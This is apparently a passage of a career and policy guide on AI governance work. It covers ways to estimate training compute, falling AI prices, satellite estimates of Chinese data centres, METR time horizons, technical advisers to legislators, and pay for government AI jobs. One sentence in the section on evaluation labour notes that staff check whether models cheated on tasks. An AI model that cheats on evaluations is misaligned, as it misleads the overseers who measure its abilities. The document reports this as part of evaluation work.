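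### Two ways to estimate training compute

An analyst who knows a model's size and how much text it trained on can use a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For every token it reads, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

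6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. To keep a model of that size below the threshold, Meta would have had to stop training at about 4.1 trillion tokens.

Many developers keep one or both of these figures secret. An analyst can then start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a company ran 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation. An H100's peak dense speed, the measure used in the export rules, is 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so the total is again about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Using the advertised speed instead would double the total.

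If the company disclosed none of this, the analyst could only estimate that it probably used 12,000 to 20,000 chips for 50 to 90 days at 30% to 50% utilisation. The lowest values together give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 7.7 × 10^25, a fivefold range. However, the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is about 2.2 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

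Even at the low end of the wider range, this model is above the EU threshold. If the central estimate were 1.2 × 10^25, the same relative error would leave the analyst unable to tell whether the model was above the threshold, and the AI Office would have to ask the company.

Newer models make the first formula harder to use. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters. If it has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, an analyst who enters the full trillion will overstate the compute twentyfold. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the good ones. Much of the compute can go into writing those attempts, and an outsider rarely knows how many there were.

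Neither formula counts the compute a model uses at run time. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much compute as it would if it wrote 100. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the model's training compute is the same.

Training compute is still useful for following the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that pace, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Epoch's summary page lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. That threshold covered only a few developers when lawmakers chose it, but it will cover many more unless the Commission raises it.

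Figures like these go out of date quickly, even at the source. The same page lists a site with the power of 700,000 H100s as the largest known AI data centre, but Epoch's own work from November 2026 implies that another has the power of over a million.

### The price of a given score

A regulator can learn little from training compute about who can afford to use an AI ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in maths, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53^4, or about 8%, of the original, a 13-fold fall.

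In their most striking example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, and an official who quoted it as typical would badly overstate the trend. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate drops to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

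For a regulator worried about a new ability, the early rate may matter more than the average. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network for a median of $168. If that price fell 13-fold in a year, the same attack would cost about $13, or about $2 at the early rate. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because none of the five benchmarks measures hacking.

The estimate also varies with the test. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another. Also, the price a customer pays may be less than the developer's costs. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses. The answer isn't in the article, and it matters to anyone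 who expects the low prices to last.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from satellite images

How much compute China has is a central question for US export controls, and companies there disclose little about it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, largely from photographs of its cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling limits how much power they can use. The table combines their account with the dated evidence in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

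| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI buildings | Many cooling units on some roofs, few on others | Four buildings; the analysts left out one whole zone |
| Estimate their power | Type, size and number of cooling units | Up to 286 megawatts |
| See what is running | Blurred colours that show fans turning, water vapour, parked cars | Three buildings, using about 170 megawatts if 76% of the racks are full |
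| Infer the chips | Huawei's chip sales about four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips |
| Convert to a common unit | A 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But the 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the true percentage could be from about 3% to 12%. A careful analyst would write that Horinger probably has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

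Horinger may not be China's largest site, either. Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has built a site with several times Horinger's power, using only Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on. If the report is right, the gap between the two countries' largest sites would be smaller once the Z.ai site was fully running.

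A comparison of single sites also can't show how much compute a country has. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, for SemiAnalysis, is over 24 gigawatts, more than 40% of the United States' 56. The 7% and 40% figures could both be right, since the first compares AI computing at two sites and the second compares electrical capacity for every kind of computing. People who want tighter export controls and people who want looser ones could each cite a figure in support.

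The common unit, the H100-equivalent, has a weakness too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, and cautions against relying on speed alone. The H20, for example, was slow at arithmetic but well suited to answering users' requests. Epoch AI has begun to publish an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

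### METR's time horizons

METR grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, then runs the model six times on each one, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

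chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human's time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and *b* = 1, a model would have an 80% chance on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour one. The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't mean that the model works for 40 hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

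METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, he reports, or growing about tenfold a year. The main difficulty is that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The update added much longer tasks.

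Even METR's staff have found the pace hard to predict. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, the leading estimate had risen from about 5 hours to 12 (95% range: 5.3 to 66), and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

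Critics have questioned both the sample and the scale. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows these tenfold gains as equal.

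The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times people took on the tasks, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would change the date on which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months, so it matters less to policymakers than the size of the factor suggests. One untested bias could affect the doubling time itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished sooner, and those tasks would look shorter than they should.

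A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most are self-contained, with answers that a computer can check. METR's November update included some that need judgement, and models did worse on them. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A minister told that a model can do "a week's work" therefore can't assume that it could do what an employee does in an ordinary week.

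### From an estimate to a rule

Compute estimates have entered the law through the AI Act's threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set out both formulas so that developers can calculate their own totals. This doesn't show that any particular research group was responsible, since the first formula was standard among AI researchers before Epoch existed.

Epoch AI says that the British government and the Stanford AI Index cite its research. A citation shows that somebody found a figure useful, perhaps to support a decision they had already made. Similarly, a rule that follows an estimate may not result from it. By 8 October 2026, Epoch had published an estimate from trade data that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, as Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief*. Six weeks later, a new US rule required licences for advanced chips going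 to Malaysia. But BIS had been worried about diversion since at least 2023 and has information that Epoch lacks, so the rule might well have been the same without the estimate.

Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after an analysis came out, or an official's explanation of the change. BIS sometimes gives such an explanation when it publishes responses to public comments. A researcher who submits an estimate as a formal comment can find out whether the agency accepted it, which is rarely possible with a blog post.

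### The job and where it leads

Small groups do most of this work. Epoch published ten pieces between 4 November and 3 December 2026, and the eight that list their authors have only one or two each. METR's update has 11 contributors. Measuring one time horizon takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks break and people have to check whether the model cheated.

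Analysts need statistics, some programming and the patience to trace a number back to where it came from. They also need to learn unfamiliar subjects quickly, such as how much heat a cooling tower can remove. For work on China, reading Chinese helps a great deal, because most primary sources are in Chinese and the largest tenant of China's data centres does not file financial accounts in the United States.

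Newcomers can produce a convincing work sample without permission, because Epoch publishes its data and many of its calculations, and METR publishes its analysis code. An applicant could estimate the compute behind a new model, show how each guess affects the total, and revise the estimate when the developer discloses more. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a good example, since it changes one assumption and shows how the results change. AI wrote nearly all of its code, so coding alone may no longer impress an employer. But when Epoch tested six AI models on its own work in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

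Lennart Heim, mentioned earlier in connection with chip rules, is the clearest example of a move from trends research into governance. He and several of Epoch's first researchers co-wrote *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an early study of how training compute had grown. By 2023 he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, working on how governments could use compute to regulate AI. He later joined RAND, where his commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States' much larger stock of advanced chips mattered more. The commentary also criticised the enforcement of export controls, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

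Others moved towards testing. Marius Hobbhahn, another author of the 2022 paper, co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. Cotra, who wrote a widely read 2020 forecast based on the compute that advanced AI might need, now works at METR. These well-known successes don't show how often trends researchers make such a move.

Researchers who study AI trends learn little about how governments work from that research. An analyst can show that the 10^25 threshold will cover more models every year. To advise the Commission on whether to raise the threshold, the analyst would also need to know how the Commission can amend it, how many models the AI Office's few dozen enforcement staff can supervise, and which companies would lobby against the change. Officials may also need an answer within days, based on data they can't share, while a researcher can usually wait for better data and publish the calculations.

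## Advising legislators and ministers on technical questions

Legislators and ministers get many of their quick answers to technical questions from technical advisers. An adviser reads the evidence for a politician who has no time to study it, explains how it bears on the decision, and often writes the first draft of a memo or an amendment. Advisers rarely have time for original research, so they depend heavily on what testers, analysts and standards experts have published.

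### From a question to a memo

A senator's chief of staff might ask on Tuesday morning whether AI models with downloadable weights are dangerous. The adviser should first find out which decision depends on the answer. If the senator is about to give a radio interview, two accurate sentences may be enough. If the Senate votes on Thursday on an amendment to restrict such models, the adviser has to work out what the amendment would prevent. Some politicians insist on knowing what harm a law would address. Representative Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House AI Task Force, had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, but he told Politico in 2024 that to legislate, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

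The adviser now has about a day and a half to gather evidence. One obvious place to start is AISI's estimate of how many months downloadable models trail the leading ones. Calling two researchers who disagree may help more than another evening of reading, because each will point out the weakest part of the other's case.

The memo should separate measurements, such as AISI's figure for the gap, from inferences, such as "Criminals will have today's best hacking tools within a year." That inference assumes that the gap stays short and that criminals can afford to run the models. A rough number is often clearer than "probably", even if the adviser isn't very sure of it, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%.

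A memo for a busy politician usually fits on a page, with the recommendation at the top and the strongest objection below it. If the politician agrees, the adviser may then draft a bill's technical definitions with a lawyer. The adviser should check the text for weaknesses before it is published, because company experts will look for them as soon as it is public.

### Drafting a bill on "the most powerful models"

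Suppose a legislator wants developers of "the most powerful models" to test them for hacking ability before release. A court couldn't apply that phrase, so the bill needs a definition. One way to compare definitions is to try them on a few imaginary developers:

- a large AI company with $40 billion in annual revenue, which trained its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP
- a start-up with $50 million in revenue, which spent its investors' money on a run of 2 × 10^26
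- a software company with $2 billion in revenue, whose efficient model took only 3 × 10^25 but hacks as well as the start-up's
- a bank with $100 billion in revenue and a small model that detects fraud.

| Definition | Whom it covers | How it ages | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | The large AI company and the start-up | Within a year or two, it covers ordinary models and misses efficient ones | The developer, before training; an agency with access to its records |
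| Developer's revenue above $500 million | The large AI company, the software company and the bank | Slowly | Accountants and tax authorities |
| A set score on a hacking test | Everyone except the bank | Quickly, if models outgrow the test | Skilled testers with access to the finished model |
| A named list | Whomever the drafters have heard of | By the next release, if it names models | Anyone |

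The compute threshold can cover unremarkable models and miss capable ones. If the software company increases its training compute fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for leading models, it will cross 10^26 in about nine months, perhaps with a model that is no longer remarkable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a newcomer could use about 10^25 in two years to match a model trained today with 10^26, and stay outside the law.

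Revenue is easy to verify but has little to do with what a model can do. Requiring high compute as well as high revenue would exempt the bank, but it would also exempt the start-up. California's legislators accepted this drawback for some of the duties in SB 53, which apply only to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

A test comes closest to measuring what worries the legislator, but developers wouldn't know whether the law applied to them until they had trained the model. The score depends on elicitation, so somebody would have to set the token budget. Somebody would also have to replace the test when it becomes too easy.

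A list that named GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would not have covered GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A list of companies would stay current longer, but the companies on it would lobby to be removed.

A reasonable draft combines several of these. Compute can decide who must notify an agency, because developers can count it in advance, and the agency can add other models after testing them. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. A developer above its threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter class, and the Commission can designate models below it. The adviser might draft:

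> "Covered model" means a model that (a) its developer trained using more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or (b) the Agency has designated because it met the criteria in Schedule 1 when the Agency tested it. The Agency shall review the number in (a) every 12 months and may change it by regulation.

This still has a gap. A student might download the large company's model and fine-tune it on a laptop. If the original 5 × 10^26 operations count towards the student's total, the student has to follow the same rules as the company. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. The American draft would need a similar sentence.

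The legislator doesn't need most of this. A briefing could say:

> The bill should require developers to notify the Agency before any training run above 10^26 operations, and to test the model before releasing it. That would cover the largest AI companies and probably a few start-ups, though many developers don't publish their figures. It would miss some smaller models that are good at hacking, so the Agency needs the power to add them. The threshold will probably be a poor guide within two years, so the Agency should be able to change it without a new law. Training compute is a crude measure, as companies will point out, but developers can check it before they start. The bill could also exempt start-ups, and you will need to decide whether saving them money is worth leaving some powerful models untested.

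The question about start-ups will probably cause the biggest argument. A similar argument arose in 2023 over proposals to license advanced AI, and Politico covered it in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would mainly burden companies with vast resources. An adviser can test both claims on the imaginary developers. If compliance cost $2 million a year, the large AI company would spend 0.005% of its revenue on it and the start-up 4%. Levine is right about small companies below the threshold, which would pay nothing, so Raji's objection applies only to small companies above it.

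### Congressional offices, science offices and think tanks

In a member of Congress's own office, one person may cover every technical subject. Committee staff specialise more and negotiate the text of bills. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress for a year, had 15 fellows there in 2026. They advise on AI, cybersecurity, export controls and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Daniel Reichert, a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office. Alexander Koch, an engineer with experience in machine learning and embedded systems, joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Most engineers have to learn how an office works before they can be useful there. The fellows' three-week orientation covered how bills become law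 and how memos shape policy.

Parliamentary science offices work for a whole legislature. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, impartial briefings for members of every party. An author there would set out the four definitions above without recommending one, and would normally have months to do it. Congress had a much larger office of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office now do some of that work.

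Think-tank staff can brief many offices on a subject they chose themselves. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later explained that it wasn't final. Some think tanks also train congressional staff. In 2026 the R Street Institute planned a six-week AI course for them, taught "through a market-oriented lens", according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*.

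### Jade Leung's posts in the British government

A minister's adviser is closer to the decision and usually works out of public view, but Jade Leung's career is unusually well documented. She helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then became governance lead at OpenAI (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). She later moved to AISI, where she became chief technology officer.

In August 2025 Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, after Matt Clifford left for personal reasons (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). An adviser who helps run the testing institute can explain a result to the Prime Minister without waiting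 for a report, and can tell the testers which questions ministers are asking. Her dual role also made both institutions depend on one person's time.

The structure around the post changed in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Responsibility for AISI was to move to the same central office as the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

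On 23 September the government announced that Leung would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street*). The job would cover AI's effects on employment and its use in public services as well as frontier models, so a specialist in testing would have a lot to learn.

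The vacancy overlapped with the dispute over the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI. Leung could still advise on security in her new posts, but the Prime Minister had no full-time AI adviser. Turnover in such posts is frequent. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was also leaving in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Advisers who leave good written records make these gaps less harmful.

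### Whether advisers change outcomes

In a farewell tribute, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain. The tribute is weak evidence of what would have happened without her, though her part in building AISI is at least easy to connect with her job there.

Fellowship programmes mostly report where their fellows work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains technologists and pays them while they work in government offices and think tanks. All of its fellowship's graduates had stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. This suggests that employers value the fellows, but it doesn't show that the fellows improved any law. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, called many of the benefits he expected "nebulous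 and long-term" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). His concrete example was a fellow who helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation comparing offices that had a technical adviser with similar offices that wanted one and didn't get one. The small number of offices would make such a comparison difficult. If 6 of 15 offices with an adviser corrected a technical error in a bill, compared with 3 of 15 without, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 32 points.

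Individual cases can only suggest that technical advisers influence policy. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that his office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The same article quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Matheny was well placed to know, but he had reason to emphasise RAND's influence.

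The licensing debate suggests that advisers can get an idea into a draft, but probably affect a bill's details more than whether it passes. In 2023 several well-connected experts supported licensing, and a Senate framework included it. By the following year IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others were lobbying against strict rules, and Lieu was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI. The best evidence of advisers' influence would be dated drafts showing what changed after technical advice. Few offices publish these, and outsiders rarely learn of mistakes that advisers corrected before publication.

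### Decisions already made and subjects outside a specialty

Sometimes a minister has already made a decision and wants a technical reason for it. Suppose the office asks for a memo explaining that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. No evidence supports that, but the adviser can honestly write that the threshold covers the largest current models and that compute is easy to count. The memo should state that the threshold was chosen for these practical reasons, because a spokesperson may otherwise present it as a scientific finding.

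Advisers also get questions on subjects they don't know well. In *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, 80,000 Hours reports that, according to experts in Washington, policy employers often want people with quite modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science. This is encouraging for applicants, but a recent graduate may end up as the most technical person in the office and get every question about chips, viruses and power grids. A machine-learning engineer can explain how testers tested a model on virology, but it takes a virologist to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a pathogen. The adviser should say so, even on a tight deadline.

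### Who pays the adviser

American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for the three senators who led on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Open Philanthropy had paid nearly $3 million to fund the first group. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

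Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so fellows might be writing rules for companies with ties to their funder.

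Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Some fellows came from AI companies, but Zwetsloot said former employees could be quite critical of those companies. Several host offices told Politico that their own staff supervised the fellows and made the decisions. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

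That promise weakens the suspicion that he was seeking a profit. The worry about the agenda is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme can influence the debate through the people who apply, without instructing anyone. But without the fellows, many offices would have had no technical adviser and would have relied more on lobbyists. Zwetsloot said he would prefer permanent government experts to fellows.

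Horizon has since gained other donors and says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Moskovitz and Tuna remained important donors, giving it $11.8 million in 2023 through Good Ventures, another of their organisations. By the time of the Washington Examiner's article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. The complaints had also shifted from licensing to export controls on chips. When Politico raised the conflict of interest in 2023, Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funded fellows. Horizon has given grants to both, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so they are not entirely independent of it. Other organisations that warn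 about AI now face similar suspicions, as Crozier (2026) shows in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

The House of Representatives forbids fellows to work on matters that benefit their sponsor, but it keeps no records of who pays them, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The Senate requires disclosure. POGO wants the House to require it too, both chambers to enforce their rules, and former fellows to wait a year before lobbying the office they served in. An adviser can also name their funder at the top of any memo that affects the funder's interests. The politician would then know to ask for a second opinion, although the memo could still be slanted.

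## Who employs these specialists, what they ask for and what they pay

Governments pay technical specialists much less than AI companies do, and many government jobs last only a year or two. Nationality can matter as much as skill. An Indian engineer could get a research post at AISI in London but couldn't apply to the EU AI Office or CAISI.

### Jobs and terms in 2026

Much of the work is ordinary engineering applied to unusual questions. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* post, which has a June 2026 application deadline, might involve building a study in which several people and AI models talk to each other and play a game. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists a research scientist job at CAISI. The scientist would work on tests, for example by checking whether automated scoring is reliable.

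The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs engineers to help apply its own rules. *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC*, on federalgovernmentjobs.us, lists duties that include advising exporters on particular transactions and reporting on the strategic uses of controlled goods. BIS's *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) is closer to security research, since the engineer looks for vulnerabilities in telecoms and computing technology.

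The AI Office expects to fill about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, budget permitting, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, as well as technology specialists, who will test models and investigate companies. Think-tank posts give more freedom. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) is a research post on AI, security and policy. GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026) is a visiting post that lets the holder choose among many kinds of project, and past scholars have worked in government on secondment.

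The AI Security Institute (AISI) also advertised its two top jobs, *Chief Research Officer* and *Director AISI*, in June. The two post-holders are equals and together lead about 200 staff.

| Employer and date | Job | Pay a year | Contract and eligibility | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, June 2026 | Research engineer | £65,000–145,000 | Any nationality possible; background checks | Python, and experience of data, machine-learning or web engineering |
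| AI Security Institute, June 2026 | Chief research officer | £230,000–240,000 | At least one year expected; wide range of nationalities | A significant body of research on frontier AI |
| AI Security Institute, June 2026 | Director | £100,000–162,500 | At least three years expected; civil service nationality rules and security clearance | A record of leading a complex, high-profile organisation |
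| NIST, for CAISSI, December 2025 | AI research scientist | $120,579–195,200 | US citizens | Expertise in evaluation methods |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, May 2026 | Computer engineer | $102,415–158,322 | Permanent; US citizens in federal service who can get a Top Secret clearance | An engineering degree or equivalent, and a year's relevant experience |
| European Commission, for the AI Office, September 2026 | Technology specialist | About €53,000–60,000, before allowances | One year, extendable to six; EU citizens | Expertise in at least one of ten areas, such as AI security or chips; two EU languages |
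| RAND, April 2026 | AI policy resident | $110,900–183,300 | Fixed term | Ability to contribute to research and lead it |
| GovAI, July 2026 | Research scholar | £75,000–103,500 | 12 months; applicants from anywhere | For GovAI's longer research fellowship, a record of useful research |

The pay shown for the AI Office comes from a European Commission listing for a different job in the same staff category. Allowances can add more to pay than experience does. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute published examples of take-home pay for the office's first technology specialists on its site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Someone who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month with two years' experience and €4,670 with more than five. With two young children as well, the more experienced specialist would take home €6,170.

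The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its engineers a civil service salary plus a technical allowance, which makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 total at the top level. The allowance is ordinary pay, except that AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. A top-level engineer therefore gets about £21,600 a year towards a pension, rather than the £42,000 they would get if the allowance counted. In an earlier AISI advert, Level 4 staff had the same total pay as now, but a base salary of £42,495 instead of £47,355. The increase in base salary adds about £1,400 a year in pension contributions.

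80,000 Hours lists METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research among the main nonprofit employers, but doesn't give their salaries. Specialists can also do policy or verification research at IAPS or on MIRI's technical governance team. AI companies have their own governance staff, who work on security, policy, model evaluations and the companies' rules for handling risk. A nonprofit may depend on grants, so an applicant should ask how long a post is funded.

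Governments had few vacancies in the autumn of 2026. None of CAISSI's six teams was hiring as of 30 September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page. The AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings in October, but four were only invitations to express interest.

### The gap with AI companies

The pay scale for most US federal staff stops at $197,200 in Washington, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. The cap was $195,200 in 2025. The highest grade, GS-15, has ten steps, but the cap makes pay the same for the last five, so a specialist who moves from the sixth step to the tenth gets no raise.

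The Federation of American Scientists says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, which would now be about $394,000. A BIS engineer at the bottom of the advertised range earns $102,415. The gap at junior level would therefore be about $292,000 a year.

If a company pays an experienced researcher $600,000, a federal specialist at the pay cap earns about $403,000 less. 80,000 Hours says the gap in dollars grows with seniority, and it is wider here than in the junior comparison, although the company pays three times the federal salary instead of nearly four.

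These calculations probably overstate how much pay many applicants would give up. Company pay often includes shares, which can lose value, and a policy analyst at an AI company may earn much less than a machine-learning researcher there. Many people who could do well at BIS or AISI would never get a research offer from a leading AI company.

Academics can earn more in government jobs. TSG Lab, a research group at Oxford, lists a two-year postdoctoral post on AI and risk at £49,119–58,265. Level 4 engineers at AISI start at £85,000, 46% more than the top of that range.

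At AISI, the minimum salary for the chief research officer, its most senior scientist, is 42% above the director's maximum, although the two have equal authority. RAND is not bound by the federal pay scale, and its AI security residents with a master's degree or PhD and three to five years' experience can earn up to $261,400.

The US government can also exceed its own cap. OPM can approve salaries of up to $253,100 for posts considered critical, according to its *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). President Trump has raised the limit to $400,000 for up to 400 posts in national-security investment programmes, in areas such as critical minerals. The government has therefore accepted that it must pay near-market salaries for some skills, but it doesn't yet pay them to AI testers. Even $400,000 is only about what a new PhD can earn at an AI company.

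### Three adverts compared

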